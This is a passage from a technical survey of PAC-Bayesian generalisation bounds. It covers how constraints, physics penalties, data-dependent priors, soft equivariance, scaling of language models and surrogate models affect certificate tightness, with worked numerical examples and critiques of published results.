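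The proof of that version has gaps, however. It replaces the network with a first-order approximation and drops the remainder, which is justified only for very small noise. The margin condition also has to hold for all inputs at once, but the ten sensitive directions depend on the input, so all the inputs together may have far more than ten. For convolutional networks, Yi and colleagues move the calculation to the frequency domain and treat the ReLU as if it acted on each frequency separately, which is also only an approximation.

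Yi and colleagues report no experiments and state their bounds only up to a constant, so they give no non-vacuous numerical bound. If we apply the constants in their proof to the optimistic three-layer network with ten classes, the low-rank version gives a divergence of about 490,000 nats instead of 17 million. The complexity term falls from 67 to 11, so the bound is still vacuous.

### Monotone and smooth models

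Other constraints limit how the prediction depends on particular inputs. For example, a *monotone* constraint might require that predicted fire severity never fall as temperature rises. Such a constraint can greatly reduce complexity. Suppose a model predicts "severe" or "not severe" from ten temperature levels and four regions, and the prior is uniform over the rules the designer allows. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a single rule adds the following penalties to its training error.

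| Allowed rules | Number of rules | log of the number, in nats | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2⁴⁰ | 27.7 | 0.124 |
| Monotone in temperature | 11⁴ | 9.6 | 0.079 |
| Ignoring temperature | 2⁴ | 2.8 | 0.054 |

The monotone constraint lowers the penalty by 4.5 percentage points, so it tightens the bound if it raises the lowest training error by less than that. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, gives a simple limit on this increase. Let R* be the lowest error in a class of models, and call a model *ablated* if it ignores the constrained features. Then

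0 ≤ R*(constrained) − R*(all) ≤ R*(ablated) − R*(all)

The right-hand side is the *ablation gap*. The inequality holds because a model that ignores temperature never predicts lower severity when temperature rises, so every ablated model satisfies the constraint. The constrained class therefore contains the ablated class, and its best member is at least as good as the best ablated model.

The theorem requires only that ablated models exist and satisfy the constraint. It covers monotonicity in either direction, convexity and Lipschitz limits on chosen features, as well as penalties that are zero for ablated models. It doesn't cover some physics priors, such as differential equations in position, when a model that ignores position violates them, as it usually does.

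Kriuk's result concerns error, not the KL term, but it holds for any measure of error, including training error. In the table's example, if dropping temperature raises the lowest training error by less than 4.5 points, the monotone constraint must tighten the bound, even if the constraint has the wrong sign. A constraint with the wrong sign can raise the error by as much as dropping the input would. Kriuk shows this with a single yes-or-no input whose correct label is always its opposite. The best non-decreasing rule then errs half the time, just like a rule that ignores the input.

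Kriuk tested the idea on 26,681 Eurasian fire records in three ordered classes, from controlled burns to wildfires. The constraints required predicted severity to rise with temperature and wind and to fall with humidity and precipitation. The table gives the results for randomly split data as macro-F1 scores, which average a measure of accuracy over the three classes; higher is better.

| | With location | Without location |
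|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.832 | 0.736 |
| Monotone in the weather | 0.782 | 0.384 |
| Weather ignored | 0.703 | 0.313 |
| Cost of the constraint | 0.050 | 0.352 |
| Ablation gap | 0.129 | 0.423 |

The same constraint reduces performance seven times as much when the model can't use latitude and longitude. A small drop in performance may therefore mean only that other features carry the same information, and is weak evidence that the physical assumption is correct.

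The theorem compares the best possible models in each class, so fitted models may not follow it. When Kriuk tested on geographic blocks 10 degrees across, the ablation gap was only 0.005, and the constrained model scored 0.020 higher than the unconstrained one. Some results violated orderings that must hold in theory, and Kriuk used these violations to estimate that the experiment could resolve differences no smaller than 0.022. The 0.020 difference is therefore too small to interpret.

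### Does a heavier physics penalty tighten the bound?

A *physics-informed neural network* learns the solution of a differential equation. Its training loss adds the error on observed data to a penalty for violating the equation at a set of chosen points, multiplied by a weight μ. Landgren and Taylor (2025), in *Predictions with limited data*, study Bayesian networks of this kind, and in an appendix they suggest that a larger μ tightens the generalisation bound. They start from a published bound for n points and add μ to the denominator:

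R ≤ R̂ + C·‖u*‖³·log n / √(n + μ)

where ‖u*‖ measures the complexity of the true solution and C is a constant.

Landgren and Taylor don't derive this formula. They tentatively introduce μ to make the bound resemble a textbook formula for regularised learning. Their formula also has no prior or KL divergence, so it isn't a PAC-Bayesian bound.

The supposed guarantee can't be right in general, because it depends on μ, which depends on the choice of units. Measuring violations in millimetres instead of metres makes the squared violations a million times larger. Dividing μ by a million then leaves training unchanged but changes the guarantee. With 40 points, setting μ = 3,960 would shrink the complexity term tenfold, whether or not the equation was correct.

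As evidence for their formula, Landgren and Taylor trained an ordinary physics-informed network on one nonlinear equation with 40 data points. As μ grew, the formula's value fell from 0.65 to 0.35, partly because μ is in the denominator. They also measured how much the network violated the equation at test points relative to training points, and this ratio fell from 1.025 to about 0.85. The fall in the ratio is an empirical result, but it comes from one network and doesn't support the formula.

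A bound that someone has derived gives a less favourable picture. Hashimoto and Iwata (2026), in *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks*, limit the Rademacher complexity of a network's violations of an equation. If the equation is a polynomial of degree r in the solution and its derivatives, the main factor in their limit is

√( 1 + ‖u‖² + … + ‖u‖^(2r) + ‖u‖^(2r) )

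where ‖u‖ is the largest norm of any function the network can represent. For ‖u‖ = 3, this factor is 4.4 at degree 1, 13 at degree 2 and 39 at degree 3. Hashimoto and Iwata conclude that nonlinearity enlarges the bound exponentially, though this happens only if ‖u‖ is above 1. The equations of fluid flow contain a term of degree 2, so learning to satisfy them may need more points than learning to satisfy a linear equation.

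In a PAC-Bayesian bound, a physics penalty can lower the KL term if the designer builds it into the prior. Let V(h) be the average violation of the equation by hypothesis h at points fixed in advance. Computing V needs no training labels, so the designer can multiply the prior weight of each h by exp(−μV(h)) and rescale. For every posterior Q, the divergence from the new prior P_μ is

KL(Q‖P_μ) = KL(Q‖P) + μ·E_Q[V] + log E_P[exp(−μV)]

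The last term is never positive, and any reduction in the divergence comes from it. Differentiating with respect to μ shows that a slightly heavier penalty lowers the divergence exactly when Q violates the equation less, on average, than P_μ does.

Suppose hypotheses with 0.1% of the prior weight satisfy the equation exactly (V = 0) and all others have V = 1. Suppose the learned posterior has an average violation of 0.01, perhaps because the equation leaves out some friction. A penalty of μ = 5 then lowers the divergence by 4.8 nats, and the best μ, about 11.5, lowers it by 6.8. At μ = 100 the reduction is only 5.9 nats, and at μ = 1,000 the divergence is 3.1 nats higher than with no penalty.

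## May the constraint be chosen with the help of the data?

The best penalty weight in the last example, μ = 11.5, depends on how much the learned posterior violates the equation, which the designer finds out only after training. Most constraints have this problem. The designer needs the data to tell whether A contains hypotheses that fit, but P_A is a valid prior only if A does not depend on the sample. A designer who uses the data to choose A has to add a correction to the bound, and the possible corrections differ greatly in size.

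### A constraint chosen too late

The earlier coin-flip example showed that a prior placed on the best-fitting rule after seeing the sample gives a false guarantee. Choosing A to contain only that rule is the same mistake, because KL(Q‖P_A) is then 0. With 2^20 rules and 100 examples, at least one rule makes 27 errors or fewer in 91 per cent of samples. For δ = 0.05, the binary-kl formula then gives a bound of at most 0.437 for a rule whose true risk is 0.5. The guarantee therefore fails in more than 90 per cent of samples, although it should fail in at most 5 per cent.

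With the uniform prior over all 2^20 rules, the divergence is 13.9 nats, and a rule with 27 errors gets a valid bound of 0.581. McAllester's theorem on subsets covers larger sets A chosen after seeing the data, but its log(1/P(A)) term cancels the reduction in divergence from conditioning the prior on A.

### A list drawn up in advance

A designer who lists K candidate constraints before seeing the data can then use the data to choose among them. As with a list of λ values, a union bound adds log K to the KL term, or 4.6 nats for 100 constraints and 13.8 for a million. In the running example, with 10,000 examples and a KL term of 500 nats, an extra 4.6 nats raises the binary-kl bound from 0.0995 to 0.1000.

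Using the data to choose a set from a list adds little to the bound's complexity term, but it may gain nothing over conditioning the prior on the union of the sets. Suppose each of 100 sets holds a thousandth of the prior weight. Conditioning on the chosen set lowers the complexity term by 6.9 nats and choosing among the 100 adds 4.6, for a net reduction of 2.3. The union holds at most a tenth of the prior weight, so conditioning on it lowers the term by at least 2.3 nats without any choice. The same argument works for any list of equally weighted sets under one prior.

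Choosing the constraint from the data helps when the candidate sets differ in size. Suppose there are ten nested sets, the first holding a tenth of the prior weight and each later set a tenth of the weight of the previous one. If the posterior fits inside the smallest set, restricting the prior to that set lowers the KL term by 23 nats, while choosing among the ten sets adds 2.3. Choosing also helps when the candidate priors are not conditioned versions of a single prior, as with Gaussian priors of different widths.

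In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy used a list of prior widths to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds on modern networks. They centred the prior on the network's random initial weights. The best variance σ² depends on the data, because it should match the distance the weights travel in training. They therefore allowed the values σ² = 0.1·exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, … and gave the j-th value a share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. These shares sum to one, so the list can be infinite. At the variance where their search started, about 0.0025, the correction is 12.3 nats.

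The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. The six networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Their learned posteriors had divergences of 5,144 to 8,558 nats, so 12.3 nats hardly matter. The bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, while the randomised networks' test errors were between 0.032 and 0.035. When Dziugaite and Roy trained one of the networks on random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound was vacuous.

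### Setting data aside for the prior

The second method splits the sample. The designer uses the first n₀ examples to build the prior in any way and computes the bound on the remaining n − n₀. The second part is independent of the first, so the prior counts as fixed in advance. The posterior may still use all n examples. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* credits this idea to Ambroladze and colleagues (2007) and Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2012).

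Choosing a constraint on the first part of the data requires no log K correction, however many candidates there are, but it leaves a smaller n in the bound. If we set aside half of the 10,000 data points in the running example and the training error stays the same, the better prior has to cut the divergence from 500 nats to 246 to keep the bound from getting looser.

Neural networks usually meet this condition easily. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, trained randomised networks on MNIST by minimising PAC-Bayesian bounds. They compared priors centred on random initial weights with priors centred on a network trained on half of the 60,000 images. The table gives their results for one training objective. The last column is the test error of the single network at the prior's centre.

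| Network | Centre of the prior | Training error | Certificate | Test error | Prior's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Random weights | 0.0951 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 | 0.8792 |
| Fully connected | Trained on half the data | 0.0204 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 |
| Convolutional | Random weights | 0.0535 | 0.2165 | 0.0513 | 0.9478 |
| Convolutional | Trained on half the data | 0.0127 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |

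The learned priors cut the certificates by more than 90 per cent, but nearly all the learning happened while the prior was being built. The posterior had the same test error as the network at the prior's centre.

The certificates in the second and fourth rows are also slightly too low. With 30,000 examples, a training error of 0.0127 gives a bound of at least 0.0157 even if the divergence is zero, but the table lists 0.0155. The published figures fit the formula if n is 60,000, the size of the whole training set.

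A smaller correction is missing too. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched a grid of settings for the lowest certificate. Only the settings that affect the prior need a correction, because the bound holds for every posterior Q at once. The grid contains 210 combinations of these settings (seven widths, three learning rates, two momentum values and five dropout rates), so the correction adds 5.3 nats. They mention such a correction in a footnote and call it insignificant. With both corrections, the certificates become about 0.032 for the fully connected network and 0.017 for the convolutional one, still far below those for random priors.

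After this kind of training, a constraint can tighten the bound only slightly. The fully connected network's divergence is about 8,300 nats from the random prior but only about 59 from the learned one. Removing all 59 nats, with the training error unchanged and n = 30,000, would lower its bound from 0.031 to 0.024. The convolutional network's bound could fall by at most 0.001.

### Private and stable priors

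A third method uses the whole sample for both the prior and the bound, but limits how much any one example can influence the prior. A randomised procedure is *ε-differentially private* if replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Dziugaite and Roy proved in 2018 that if such a procedure chooses the prior P_S from the sample S, then with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q,

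kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P_S) + log(4√n/δ) )/n + ε²/2 + ε·√( log(4/δ)/(2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 2.7 nats at ε = 0.01, 65 nats at ε = 0.1 and 5,149 nats at ε = 1. If a private prior with ε = 0.1 halves the divergence in the running example to 250 nats, the bound falls from 0.0995 to 0.078. It would fall to 0.069 if the same prior had been fixed in advance.

This penalty doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a private procedure can choose from an infinite list, but its choice can depend only weakly on the data. The standard method draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λ₀·score), where the score could be the lowest training error that a constraint allows. This is private with ε = 2λ₀/n, so λ₀ is 50 when ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000. A constraint that lowers the error by 0.1 is then 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that doesn't,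 but a constraint that lowers it by 0.01 is only 1.6 times as likely. With 100 candidates, the union bound adds a penalty of 4.6 nats and lets the designer choose the best one outright.

Private selection makes more sense for continuous choices, such as the centre of a Gaussian prior over a network's weights. Sampling exactly from the required distribution is infeasible there, so Dziugaite and Roy substituted a noisy form of gradient descent and proved that a centre close enough to a private one still gives a bound. This assumes that the noisy descent has nearly converged. They could not check that assumption, but none of their bounds fell below the measured error.

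On MNIST, they fixed λ₀ at 1,000 for the prior and varied λ for the posterior:

| λ for the posterior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The more accurate classifiers have looser bounds. The privacy correction accounts for only about one percentage point. The rest comes from the divergence, which is also hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

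Differential privacy is a strict form of *stability*, the property that replacing one example changes a procedure's output only slightly. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* uses stability directly. A fixed prior matters only at the step of the proof that swaps two averages, so a designer can skip the swap if there is another way to limit the average of M(S). One prior that allows this is a Gibbs distribution on the same sample, proportional to a fixed base distribution times exp(−γR̂). For a fixed learning rule with posterior Q,

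R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P_S) + 2(1 + 2γ/√n) + log((1+√e)/δ) ) / √n

With n = 10,000, γ = 100 and δ = 0.05, a learner that uses the prior as its posterior gets a gap of 0.10. Each nat of divergence from the prior adds 0.01, so the bound is above 5 at 500 nats. The ordinary square-root form adds only 0.159 at the same divergence. This version suits posteriors that stay within a few nats of the prior.

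### Would a test set do better?

Anyone who sets data aside could simply use them as a test set. For a single model chosen without the n_test held-out examples, the *Chernoff test bound* is

kl( R̂_test ‖ R ) ≤ log(1/δ) / n_test

If the posterior Q equals a prior built on the first part of the data, the PAC-Bayesian bound on the second part is this same formula with log(2√n_test) added to the numerator. Training the posterior is worthwhile only if it lowers the error enough to offset that term and the divergence.

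Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked fourteen published certificates that used learned priors. For each, they computed the test bound that the network at the prior's centre would have had. This test bound was lower than the PAC-Bayesian certificate in thirteen cases. Five of the fourteen are shown here.

| Data | Held-out examples | PAC-Bayesian certificate | Test bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (e-mails) | 1,840 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
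| Electricity (price movements) | 18,124 | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0279 | 0.0224 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0155 | 0.0120 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 18,000 | 0.167 | 0.156 |

Electricity is the exception. The test bounds are reconstructions that combine each network's error on a separate test set with the size of the held-out part. The CIFAR-10 rows are based on 18,000 held-out images, but the correct number is 15,000, because a prior trained on 70 per cent of the 50,000 training images leaves 30 per cent. Correcting this raises the test bounds by less than 0.001 and changes none of the comparisons.

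The objection is hard to answer where data are plentiful, because a test bound is simpler and usually lower. It also covers one fixed network, whereas the PAC-Bayesian certificate covers a predictor that draws new weights for every image. In 2017, held-out bounds for Dziugaite and Roy's networks were around 3 per cent, while their PAC-Bayesian bounds were between 16 and 22 per cent. Picard-Weibel and colleagues add that a certificate explains little if it relies on a network trained on the first part of the data, because that network must already generalise well. Such a certificate is equally poor evidence that a constraint tightens bounds if the designer found the constraint by training on half the data.

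### When labels are scarce

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reply that a learner should not have to set aside any data. They call a method *self-certified* if it trains the predictor on every example and also produces a reasonably tight certificate. Such a method needs no validation set. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, lower certificates were associated with lower test errors, so a designer could use the certificates to choose settings.

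With a split prior, every example trains the predictor, but only the second part of the data enters the bound. A test bound, however, applies only to a model trained without the test data. Retraining on all the data afterwards will probably produce a better model, but the test bound doesn't cover it.

Foong and colleagues tested the reply on synthetic tasks with 30 examples each, where it should be strongest. The best PAC-Bayesian learners built a prior from 12 examples, computed the bound on the other 18 and trained the posterior on all 30. Their average certificates were lower than any Chernoff test bound. The exact binomial test bound was lower still, but the classifier it certified had about twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian ones.

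The choice of formula matters at this size. If a classifier makes one error on 18 held-out examples and δ = 0.1, the exact binomial bound is 0.20 and the Chernoff bound is 0.24. The binary-kl PAC-Bayesian bound is 0.35, even with Q = P, where the divergence is zero. Foong and colleagues prove that no bound from the generic PAC-Bayesian theorem can match the binomial one when Q = P. It is an open problem whether some other PAC-Bayesian bound can.

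The priors in this experiment came from a neural network trained on 80,000 similar tasks to turn 12 examples into a prior, an advantage few designers have. Using such a network is legitimate because those tasks were independent of the 30 examples in the bound. A designer with access to related data sets could choose a constraint in the same way.

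## Is a hard restriction better than a soft preference?

A designer who is unsure about a constraint doesn't have to choose between imposing it and dropping it. Before seeing the data, the designer can mix the conditioned prior P_A with the full prior P:

P_w = w·P_A + (1−w)·P

where w is between 0 and 1. This *mixture prior* gives extra weight to the hypotheses in A but excludes nothing that P allows. For every hypothesis, P_w(h) is at least w·P_A(h) and at least (1−w)·P(h). Putting these two facts into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for every posterior Q,

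KL(Q‖P_w) ≤ KL(Q‖P_A) + log(1/w)

KL(Q‖P_w) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(1/(1−w))

With w = 1/2, the divergence is therefore at most 0.69 nats above the lower of the two. This adds at most 0.0035 to the linear bound when λ = 200.

In the earlier worked example with this λ, conditioning the prior on A lowered the bound by 0.034 when A was rich in good hypotheses and raised it by 0.39 when A contained none. In the first case, the mixture gives a bound of 0.105 and the hard constraint gives 0.101. In the second, the mixture gives 0.151 and the hard constraint gives 0.540. If these were the only two possibilities, a designer would have to be more than 99.1 per cent sure that A was rich in good hypotheses for the hard constraint to give a lower bound on average.

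A designer that confident could also raise w. If A is a good constraint with probability p, the expected increase in the KL term is at most p·log(1/w) + (1−p)·log(1/(1−w)), and this bound is smallest at w = p. At w = p = 0.99, the mixture adds at most 0.01 nats if A is a good constraint and at most 4.6 nats if it isn't.

For the best linear bound, the effect of the mixture has an exact formula. With Q̂ again the Gibbs posterior under the full prior,

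improvement over P = (1/λ)·log( w·Q̂(A)/P(A) + 1 − w )

When the data raise the weight of A, the mixture gives a tighter bound than P and a slightly looser one than P_A. When the data lower it, the order reverses, but the mixture's bound is still close to the best of the three.

Mixing still requires knowledge of the problem to tighten the bound. If the favoured piece of H is picked at random, with probability proportional to its prior weight, the bound never improves on average, just as with a hard constraint. With w = 1/2, however, the bound can worsen by at most log(2)/λ.

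### Preferring simple or symmetric models

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data rarely obey them exactly. He recommends keeping a flexible hypothesis space and preferring simple solutions within it, which he calls a *soft inductive bias*. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) similarly argues that if a model's prior excludes the truth, more data will only make the posterior concentrate on a wrong answer.

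Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. On three regression problems, he compared a polynomial of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with the penalty. The penalised polynomial matched or outperformed the other two at every sample size.

The extra terms need not loosen a PAC-Bayesian bound, because the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior whose variance shrinks with the order of the term. Suppose the coefficient of x^j has prior variance 2^(−j) and the inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the posterior leaves every coefficient from order 10 upwards at its prior distribution, those coefficients add nothing to the KL divergence, even if there are infinitely many of them. Together they add noise to the prediction with a standard deviation of at most 0.044. If every coefficient had prior variance 1 instead, 100 extra terms could add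 noise with a standard deviation of 10. Narrowing their posterior until that fell to 0.044 would add about 490 nats to the KL divergence.

Symmetry needs a similar treatment. A designer can mix a Gaussian prior with a prior on exactly symmetric networks, but a network that is only nearly symmetric gains nothing from the symmetric part, which gives it no weight. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) instead spreads the prior around the symmetric networks, by writing each layer as the sum of an equivariant part and an unrestricted part and giving the unrestricted part a smaller prior variance. The network then uses the unrestricted part mainly for whatever the equivariant part can't explain.

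Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent weight directions, ten of which preserve the symmetry, and the network tolerates noise of standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. Let the learned weights have a squared length of 10 in the symmetric directions. The table compares two priors. The flat prior has standard deviation 1 in every direction, while the soft prior has standard deviation 1 in the ten symmetric directions and 0.1 in the other 990.

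| Length of the asymmetric part of the weights | KL with the flat prior | KL with the soft prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,813 | 23 |
| 1 | 1,813 | 73 |
| 6 | 1,831 | 1,823 |

A hard constraint also gives a KL term of 23 nats, but it can't represent the networks in the last two rows. The soft prior gives a tighter bound than the flat one until the asymmetric part reaches a length of about 6, nearly twice that of the symmetric part.

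Finzi and colleagues measured test error but did not compute generalisation bounds. In one experiment, they compared a soft version of a convolutional network with a fully connected network and an ordinary convolutional one on five data sets. Convolution suits CIFAR-10, but the other four data sets are tables of numbers that they rearranged into images, so convolution has no natural meaning there.

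| Data | Fully connected | Soft convolution | Hard convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (error rate) | 37.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Energy (squared error) | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility (squared error) | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum (squared error) | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On CIFAR-10, the soft preference recovered nearly all the benefit of the hard constraint. On tabular data, it avoided much of the harm the constraint caused, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. In simulations of physical systems, the soft model did about as well as the equivariant model when the symmetry was exact, and about as well as the unrestricted model when the symmetry was wrong. The soft model did better than both when wind or another disturbance broke the symmetry slightly.

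A soft preference can still make predictions worse. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots. Over 100 steps, the soft preference reduced the error for a swimming robot from 3.9 to 2.75 per cent but raised it for a four-legged robot from 16 to 20 per cent.

### What hard constraints still offer

Hard constraints can save a great deal of computation. A convolutional layer with one 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, while a fully connected layer between two 32 × 32 images has more than a million. The soft convolutional network keeps all the weights of the fully connected one, so it saves none.

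A hard constraint also determines how a model behaves on inputs unlike its training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network that is exactly equivariant under three-dimensional rotations with an unrestricted one. Training the unrestricted network on rotated copies brought its task error down to the equivariant network's level but never made it exactly equivariant. When the training data covered only some rotations, making the unrestricted network larger neither brought its task error down to that level nor made it exactly equivariant.

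The soft version in the same work adds the two networks together and penalises the output of the unrestricted one. The strength of this penalty can be tuned, but the paper notes that this involves a trade-off. The penalty is an average over the data, so it doesn't directly control the unrestricted network's output at rotations missing from the data. A hard constraint applies at those rotations too, but a PAC-Bayesian bound doesn't reflect this advantage because it covers only new examples from the training distribution.

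A constraint may be less exact in practice than its design suggests. Wilson cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that trained vision transformers, which have no built-in shift symmetry, can be more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks. Convolutional networks lose some of their symmetry when they reduce an image's resolution.

A designer who knows that a constraint is true has little reason to hedge. For example, the order in which a file lists the points of a three-dimensional shape carries no information about the shape. Setting w = 1 then removes the log(1/w) nats that hedging would add, at no risk, though the reduction is small.

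### Where does the preference come from?

Ebtekar and colleagues object that a flexible class with a soft preference can fit any data but may overfit unless the preference suits the task. A small hypothesis class prevents overfitting, but its best member may fit the data badly. In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the small class guarantees a small KL term and the flexible class guarantees a low training error, but neither guarantees that the sum of the two terms is small.

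They support this with a *No Free Lunch* theorem. Suppose there are N possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of n inputs. Then k^(N−n) functions agree with those labels. For any unseen input, each of the k labels is correct under an equal share of these functions, so a learner that starts with a uniform prior over functions does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Experience with earlier tasks doesn't help, because the same count applies to sequences of tasks. A useful prior must therefore include some assumption that doesn't come from the data.

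They propose a very large mixture. They consider a learner that predicts a sequence one symbol at a time and incurs a loss of log(1/p) on each, where p is the probability it assigned to the symbol that occurs. If the learner mixes many predictors and gives the i-th a weight w_i, its total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most log(1/w_i), by the same proof as for the mixture prior above. An equal mixture of a million predictors therefore loses at most 13.8 nats more than the best of them over the whole sequence, however long it is.

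*Solomonoff induction* takes this to the limit by mixing all computer programs and giving shorter ones more weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and any prior favours "simple" hypotheses under some language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure length relative to q, a store of all the information available to the learner beforehand. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting mixture by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the predictor's code contains and q lacks.

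This gives a principled reason to favour known constraints without excluding anything else. If q contains the laws of fluid flow or a library of equivariant networks, predictors that use them can be written as short programs, so they get a large weight. The original weights of the safety judges discussed earlier played the same role.

The theorem doesn't produce certificates, though, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction and the theorem limits only how much worse the mixture can predict than other predictors. If every available program predicts badly, the mixture may too. Ebtekar and colleagues think modern AI systems roughly approximate such a mixture, but they call the evidence preliminary.

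### Do more parameters mean a larger penalty?

Flexible models usually have many parameters, but this alone doesn't make PAC-Bayesian bounds loose, because a weight adds nothing to the KL term if its distribution is the same in the posterior as in the prior. Some researchers think otherwise, and *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) calls the KL term's growth with the number of parameters the main issue of the framework. The KL term does grow this way when the posterior is Gaussian and narrower than its prior by the same factor in every direction. At a tenth of the prior's width, each weight adds 1.8 nats.

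Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues even found smaller KL terms for larger networks, which Picard-Weibel and colleagues attribute to larger networks learning better priors from part of the data. Suppose a small network's prior is split evenly between training errors of 2 and 10 per cent. With λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior puts almost all its weight on the better half, and its KL divergence from the prior is 0.69 nats. If a larger network's prior is split evenly between 1 and 2 per cent, the posterior shifts less because the errors are closer, and the divergence is only 0.11 nats.

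The explanation assumes that larger networks generalise better after training on the first part of the data, which is the fact a theory of generalisation ought to explain.

With a data-free prior based on description length, a larger model can have a smaller penalty than a smaller model if it compresses better. Wilson reports that trained networks with more parameters can compress to a smaller size than those with fewer. He suggests that solutions which tolerate changes to their weights fill a growing share of the space as networks get larger, but he considers the full explanation an open question.

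For language models, the number of training examples usually grows too. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. For N parameters stored in b bits each, D training tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, they prove that

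new loss ≤ training loss + C·log V + s·√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where C is approximately (N/D)·b·log 2. The number s measures how unpredictably the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding the weights. The guarantee covers a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model.

At four bits per weight, a model with 1 billion parameters takes 2.8 billion nats to describe, and one with 10 billion takes 28 billion. But the larger model is trained on ten times as many tokens, so C is 0.14 in both cases. In a typical example with three bits per weight, the terms added to the training loss total about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2, so the bound is about 3.8, well below the 11 nats of uniform guessing.

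The proof allows each token to depend on the ones before it, which weakens the guarantee. The "new loss" is the average loss over tokens redrawn in their original contexts from the training data, so the bound doesn't cover new documents.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it failed to quantise properly. The bound fell as the models grew. By their fitted formula, the term s·√C falls from about 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion, and the quantisation gap also shrinks. The two largest terms, C·log V and √(2C), stay the same if the number of bits per weight is fixed.

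To argue that C itself should fall, they estimate how much information a model takes in during training. They sum the loss on each token when the model first sees it, then subtract the final model's loss on the same tokens. The result grows roughly like the square root of N, so the information per token falls with scale. For the Pythia models this estimate is larger than the simple count of bits, and they expect it to become the smaller of the two only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. It also isn't a strict upper limit on the model's description length, because one of its two parts is only an estimate. The argument makes a shrinking penalty plausible, but "provably" in the title describes the bound better than it describes this trend.

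### Certifying an unrestricted model through a surrogate

If the aim is only to obtain a guarantee, the deployed model may not need a constraint at all. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain show in *Bound to Disagree* how to transfer a guarantee from a simpler model. Let f be the *target*, the model that someone wants to deploy, and let h be a *surrogate* with a good bound of its own. Whenever f makes a mistake, either h makes a mistake too or the two models disagree. Therefore

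R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr[ f and h disagree ]

Measuring disagreement between the two models doesn't require labels. The designer runs both on m fresh unlabelled inputs, counts the disagreements, and uses the exact binomial bound to get an upper limit on the probability that the models disagree. The target can have any design and any number of parameters, as long as it wasn't trained on those inputs.

Bazinet and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network on MNIST and an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The targets had test errors of 0.50 and 5.84 per cent, respectively. The table gives the bounds on the targets for four kinds of surrogate.

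| Surrogate | Bound on MNIST target | Bound on CIFAR-10 target |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Trained on a specially chosen subset | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Compressed | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayesian | 4.83% | 28.13% |

This is much tighter than a norm-based bound on the same MNIST target, which exceeds 300 million per cent. But the best surrogate in the table has the same architecture as the target and no constraint on its weights. Its own guarantee is a test bound computed on the labelled examples left out of its random subset. The compressed and PAC-Bayesian surrogates also get much of their accuracy from earlier training on 20 to 70 per cent of the training set.

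The method works badly when the target f is much more accurate than the surrogate h. The two models must disagree at least as often as their error rates differ, so the bound on f's error can't be lower than 2R(h) − R(f). The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate has a test error of 14.95 per cent and the target has an error of about 6 per cent, so even with unlimited data the bound could hardly fall below 24 per cent.

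Certifying the error is much easier with labels. In these experiments, the roughly 10,000 "unlabelled" inputs for each task came from the labelled training sets. An ordinary test bound using their labels would have certified errors of about 0.7 per cent on MNIST and 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The surrogate method is therefore useful mainly when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

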